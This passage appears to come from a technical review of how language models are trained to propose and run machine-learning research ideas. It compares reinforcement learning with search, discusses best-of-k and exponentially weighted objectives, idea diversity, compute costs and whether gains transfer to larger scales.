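Si and colleagues suggest that complex ideas fail more often, so the model learns to avoid them. In the first 20 rounds, the 30% of ideas with the longest reasoning consistently ran successfully less often than the 30% with the shortest. The model's reasoning also became much shorter during training. Length is only a rough measure of complexity, so this supports the explanation without proving it.

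The executor failed on some promising ideas. During the search, Opus 4.5 proposed mixing each token's representation with those of the previous two or three tokens before each attention layer. The executor couldn't run this idea, which resembles the "canon layer" a researcher had recently published.

Under these rewards, such a failure loses much more than a good idea gains. The best speedrun solution from the search would earn about 0.318, only 4% more than the starting program, while a failure earns nothing. An idea this good would have to run successfully more than 96% of the time to earn a higher average reward than a harmless change that always runs. On the mathematics problem, where the rewards are further apart, the best idea would need a success rate of only 69%.

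A search has different priorities, because it keeps only the best result. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of $k$ attempts as the expected maximum reward:

$$\text{Best-of-}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(r_1, \ldots, r_k)\right]$$

For $k = 1$, the expected best score is the average score. Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.48, while a bold one scores 0.69 one time in five and 0 otherwise. The bold idea averages only 0.14. With ten independent attempts at each, the expected best score is 0.48 for the safe idea and 0.62 for the bold one. Training for the average teaches the model to prefer the safe idea, although the bold one is better for a search that can make ten attempts.

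This suggests two remedies, a better executor or a different objective. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) tests how models choose research directions, and one of its cases closely matches this one. The researchers in that case chose to improve the executor so that complex ideas would run, while Opus 4.5 chose to change the objective because over 90% of ideas already ran in some settings. The break-even rates above suggest that a better executor could help a good deal on the mathematics problem but would have to be almost perfect to help on the speedrun.

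### Making the ideas more varied

Si and colleagues tried three changes to the training on the mathematics problem. They added earlier results to the prompt, rewarded longer outputs, and penalised ideas whose wording resembled the previous round's. The length reward stopped the reasoning from getting shorter, but the total reward didn't rise. With the similarity penalty, the reward rose about as much as before. None of the changes brought a clear gain in the early rounds, so Si and colleagues stopped these runs.

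Penalising similar wording may not keep a model's methods varied, because the model can describe the same method in many ways. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose improvements to software, using a second model's prediction of each idea's success as the reward. Measures of variety in wording changed by 2–8%, while measures of variety in method changed by 18–29%. More accurate predictors narrowed the range of methods further. The most common type of method made up 49.1% of ideas with the least accurate predictor and 62.5% with the most accurate.

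In this experiment, training raised both the average reward and the best of eight on the training task. On other tasks, the average fell slightly and the best of eight hardly changed, because the model had learned which methods suited the training task and that knowledge didn't transfer.

Zou, Feng and colleagues therefore lower the reward for types of method that usually score well, except for the best idea of each type in a group. In tests on a real recommendation system, this raised the chance that at least one of three ideas worked from 79% to 83%. The chance that a single idea worked barely changed, from 68% to 69%.

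### Training for the best result

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, changed the objective itself. They train a model on a single problem and care only about the best solution it finds. Their method maximises

$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward. When $\beta$ is close to zero, this ranks ideas by their average reward, and as $\beta$ grows, the highest rewards count for more. In the example above, the bold idea overtakes the safe one when $\beta$ is above about 7.6. The method adjusts $\beta$ during training, because a high value makes early training unstable and a low one gives too little weight to small improvements later.

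The method also starts many attempts from earlier solutions. It chooses these solutions with a tree-search rule that scores each one by the best result obtained from it so far. This avoids the problem with average scores in ordinary MCTS.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried to separate these effects by having the model write a fast GPU program, and they gave each version of the method 25,600 attempts. The best human program in their comparison took 1,371 microseconds.

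| Training objective | Builds on earlier solutions | Best run time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No training (best-of-N) | No | 5,352 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| Favours the best rewards | No | 5,274 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| Favours the best rewards | Yes | 1,203 |

Si and colleagues' RL resembled the method in the second row, which hardly improved on best-of-N. Building on earlier solutions made the largest difference, even without training. Training for the average reward then cut the run time by 4%, while training for the best rewards cut it by 42%. Each figure seems to come from a single run, so small differences mean little, but the 42% cut is large.

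Ramasubramanian and colleagues found something similar. They trained a small model to rewrite slow programs. The reward was the speedup, or 0 for a wrong program, so copying the original always earned 1. With GRPO, the model learned to copy, and the best of its 1,024 programs ran on average at 0.98 times the original's speed.

Their alternative objective gives more weight to rewards that the model rarely reaches. If $p(\tau)$ is the probability that an attempt scores above $\tau$, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two objectives are

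$$\text{average reward} = \int_0^1 p(\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad \text{alternative} = \int_0^1 \log p(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Because of the logarithm, the same increase in probability counts 100 times as much for a score that only 1% of attempts reach as for one that nearly all attempts reach. With this objective, the best of 1,024 programs was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original. The average reward also rose, to 2.92, so GRPO's tendency toward copying had kept even the average low.

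These tasks suit such objectives better than machine learning experiments do. The program-rewriting task uses simulated run times, which contain no timing noise. When scores are noisy, an objective that favours the highest rewards also favours rewards that are high only by luck. Frontis-MA1 used similar exponential weights on machine learning programs, but its main comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

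*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) comes closer to Si and colleagues' setup. It uses the exponential objective to train a small model that proposes changes, while a separate model with fixed weights implements them.

### What RL and search cost

Each speedrun experiment takes up to 25 minutes on eight GPUs, or 3.3 GPU-hours:

| Method | Ideas | Maximum GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 68 × 128 ≈ 8,700 | about 29,000 |
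| Search with one model | 10 × 80 = 800 | about 2,700 |

RL therefore used up to 11 times as much compute for experiments. Both figures are upper bounds, because failed runs stop early. They also leave out the compute used by the language models, and the search used larger commercial models. On the mathematics problem, RL tested about 10,200 ideas, compared with 500 for each search.

The extra training could be worthwhile if the model were useful on many later problems, but a model that has learned to repeat two ideas for one program is unlikely to help with others.

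### Was the comparison fair?

Si and colleagues' results don't show that search is better than RL in general, because their searches used Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all much stronger than Qwen3-30B, the model they trained with RL. Even the larger Qwen3-235B reached only 50.2% on the mathematics problem with 50 independent ideas, which GPT-5 implemented. A fairer test would run the same search with Qwen3-30B before and after RL.

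The training also used only one prompt per problem. The model always started from the original program in the main experiments, so it never practised building on an earlier result, unlike Tian and Yang's model. It could raise its reward by finding one or two safe answers and repeating them, which is harder with varied tasks, such as the 134 competitions that Cai and colleagues used to train AceGRPO.

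Later training on many tasks did raise medal rates on MLE-bench Lite in MLExpert, SandMLE and AceGRPO. The medal rate is a measure between the average and the best result, because it counts only the final solution of each run, and a run can include a long search. Du and colleagues, for example, allow up to 3,000 steps in 12 hours. A higher medal rate can therefore mean that the model finds better solutions.

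But a higher medal rate can also mean that the model succeeds more reliably. If a model wins a medal in three out of ten runs on a task before training and nine out of ten after, its medal rate triples even if its best run is no better. Researchers could separate the two effects by reporting the best score from many runs on each task, before and after training.

### Do small-scale gains hold at larger scale?

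Si and colleagues did not test their solutions on larger models or other datasets, and they warn that the gains may not carry over. Yang, one of the researchers, writes in the thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026) that the main bottleneck is finding ideas that "generalize beyond narrow benchmarks".

Some parts of a solution are more likely than others to transfer to larger models. The best speedrun solution combines changes to the network with finely tuned settings, such as a learning rate that rises gradually to 0.00168 over the first 173 steps. Those settings may not transfer, but more general improvements can, as the Muon optimizer did.

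A good idea can also fail in a small experiment. In the mathematics search, Sonnet 4.5 proposed rewarding a model for giving varied answers to the same question, an idea similar to a method other researchers had recently published. The experiment reached 19.2% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the starting program. The idea may not suit this problem, but the low score could also be due to the code or the short training time.

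Some evidence suggests that improvements transfer between datasets. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also had their model improve a program that removes noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells. The model trained on pancreas data, and they tested the resulting program on two other datasets. The score rose from 0.64 to 0.71 on one and from 0.64 to 0.73 on the other. A biologist who reviewed the work cautioned that better benchmark scores may not lead to new biological insights.

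Testing at a larger scale can take more compute than the search itself. Training a model ten times as large on ten times as much text takes roughly 100 times as much compute. One speedrun experiment would then need about 330 GPU-hours, and testing ten finalists would take 3,300, compared with at most 2,700 for the whole search.
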